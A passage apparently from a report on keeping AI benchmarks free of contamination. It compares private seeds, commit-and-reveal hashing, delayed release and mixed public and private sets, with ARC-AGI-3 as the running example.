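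Renewing the opponents does not hide the rules either. Murphy has published the game logs, so others can recompute the ratings, but developers can also use the logs for training. The release did not include the software that runs new games, so outsiders cannot yet rerun the tournament.

### Private seeds, delayed release and mixed sets

The most direct protection is to keep the seeds private, but outsiders then cannot rerun the test and have to trust the evaluator's account. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends hiding the live test items but publishing the procedure: who runs the benchmark, how they produce the items, how they test for contamination and when they retire an item. Publishing the procedure helps outsiders judge whether the test was sound, but they still cannot check a particular episode for mistakes.

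Private seeds must also be hard to guess. If the generator is public and the evaluator uses seeds from 0 to 999, a developer can generate all those worlds and train on them. A private world does not stay entirely private once a hosted model has played in it, because every observation passes through the provider's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps two hidden sets of 55 games each for ARC-AGI-3, one for testing models through outside providers and the other for its competition.

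An evaluator can prove that the seeds did not change by publishing a hash of the seed list combined with a long random string before the test. After the test, they release the list and the string so that anyone can recompute the hash. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses a similar commit-and-reveal procedure for the predictions of forecasting agents. The hash does not prove that the seeds were chosen fairly, since the evaluator could have tried a hundred lists before committing to the one that favored their own agent. A better method for generated worlds is to compute the seeds from a number that nobody controls, such as a lottery result announced after every developer has submitted a fixed agent. The seeds are then fresh for that round, and anyone can check them immediately.

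With delayed release, the evaluator publishes the seeds once a round is over. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes testing all eligible models together on undisclosed items, then releasing the items for research and never using them for scores again. Writing replacement items by hand takes a lot of work, but a generator can supply new seeds with almost none. The drawback is that nobody can check a result while it is new, and the tested models may no longer be available when the seeds come out, as happened in Sarkar's study. A model released after the round also cannot take the same test on equal terms, so its score must be linked to the earlier scores before they can be compared.

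Mixed designs publish some seeds and keep others private. Outsiders can use the public seeds to find bugs and confirm that their copy of the environment gives the same scores, while official results come from the private seeds. How similar the two sets should be depends on their purpose. A test for leaks needs both sets to come from the same distribution, because otherwise a gap in scores may only mean that one set is harder. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation instead made the 25 public games easier and deliberately left out many of the private games' mechanics, so practising on the public games helps less.

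That choice makes public scores almost useless for predicting private ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games and rightly claims only that the public set is saturated. The experimenters hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but two of the models were released after the games were made public and might have recognised them from the screen alone.
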